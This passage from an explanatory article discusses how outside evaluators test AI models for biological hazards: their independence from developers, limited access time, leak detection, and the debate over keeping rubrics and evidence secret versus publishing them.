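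These rules deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the next model, which could make it reluctant to publish harsh criticism. SecureBio's full report compares the assessment with a standard for independent testing called AEF-1. The comparison is useful to readers, but SecureBio helped write the standard and is judging its own work.

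An outside evaluator also has to trust that the variant without safeguards has all the knowledge of the model the developer will release. This is easier to verify with an open-weight model. If the developer gives evaluators the weights before release, the evaluators can publish a hash of them, and anyone can later check that the released weights match.

SecureBio withholds the solutions and scoring information for its private tests from developers too, and forbids them to train on any part of those tests. It shares some tasks with nobody, and compares models' scores on the shared and unshared tasks to detect leaks.

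#### Time limits

SecureBio had 15 working days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, but only a week with the updated configurations. It had access to an earlier model, GPT-5.5, for eight days in April 2026, six of them working days. At the *SciHazard* panel's pace of almost an hour and a half per answer, one expert working eight-hour days could grade about 80 answers in 15 days and about 30 in six. Short access periods therefore push evaluators towards short answers and automatic grading.

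Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can test it for as long as they like, but the developer can't recall it if a tester finds a problem. Outside grading can affect the release decision only if the developer allows enough time for it beforehand.

### The dispute over secret evidence

Critics argue that the public shouldn't have to accept claims about dangerous models on evidence it can't examine. Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found many too vague to interpret. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 set one danger threshold at five times the 25% that people scored with the internet alone, which works out to 125%. The threshold might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic gave neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores.

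Ho and Berg accept that publishing a rubric could be dangerous. They doubt that this explains all the secrecy, because companies also leave out harmless facts, such as the range of a scale or who did the testing. They point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or understate the risk, since they must do extra safety work if they find danger.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares companies' reports with the STREAM reporting standard, gives some support for this. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 8 of 22 applicable criteria for its long-form biological threat questions. It met only 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, which consists of harmless questions about published protocols. The hazard may explain why OpenAI disclosed less about the threat questions, but it can hardly explain most of the gaps for ProtocolQA. The report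 on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19 criteria for its best-documented test, and the report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 for its best-documented test.

The essay *Propaganda or Science* makes a stronger objection to the use of secret evidence in policy. It follows up every citation about biological risk in a paper that argued against releasing the most capable models openly. The best evidence it found was statements by Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. After experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would, though the effect was probably small at the time.

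The essay asks what "small" meant, and whether the experts had spent as long looking for the same information online. It accepts Anthropic's judgment as some evidence, but argues that a ban needs published experiments. The statements date from the Claude 2 era, and researchers have since published controlled studies, including Active Site's trial with novices. The objection still applies to any policy based on an unpublished test.

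Evaluators reply that publishing a rubric can do irreversible harm, whereas someone who wrongly withholds it can still publish it later. Atanda and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which started an anthrax programme around 2001 with the help of articles in scientific journals. The planned attack never happened, but the articles' authors had no way to withdraw what they had published. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said that information is very difficult to control after it is given to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

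The argument from irreversibility also supports the critics when the model has open weights. If a developer releases a dangerous model because nobody could spot the mistake in a secret test, the release can't be undone either. Secrecy reduces the risk from the test material but increases the risk that a grading error goes unnoticed.

Evaluators differ on how much to keep secret. Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that hiding a weakness doesn't stop adversaries from finding it, and they published their method for that reason. The argument is more convincing for a general weakness, which many people could discover, than for a checked answer to a hazardous question, which would save an attacker the work of checking it. Kaunismaa and colleagues roughly followed this distinction in deciding what to publish. In a piece that AISI summarizes, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly wants evaluators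 to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but to withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks.

Few of the critics' demands require publishing a dangerous answer. Developers could state the range of a scale, the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and their rate of agreement without revealing how to make anything. The remaining dispute is over who should check the part that has to stay secret. Ho and Berg would put more trust in outside evaluators than in developers, but they note that outsiders often lacked access before release and sometimes didn't name the models they had tested.

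How much checking a result needs depends on how it will be used. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out danger, even though its tests were not strong evidence of it. A developer can reasonably restrict its own model on evidence that only its staff have seen. But before a government stops others from releasing a model, experts with no stake in the outcome should at least regrade a sample of the answers.
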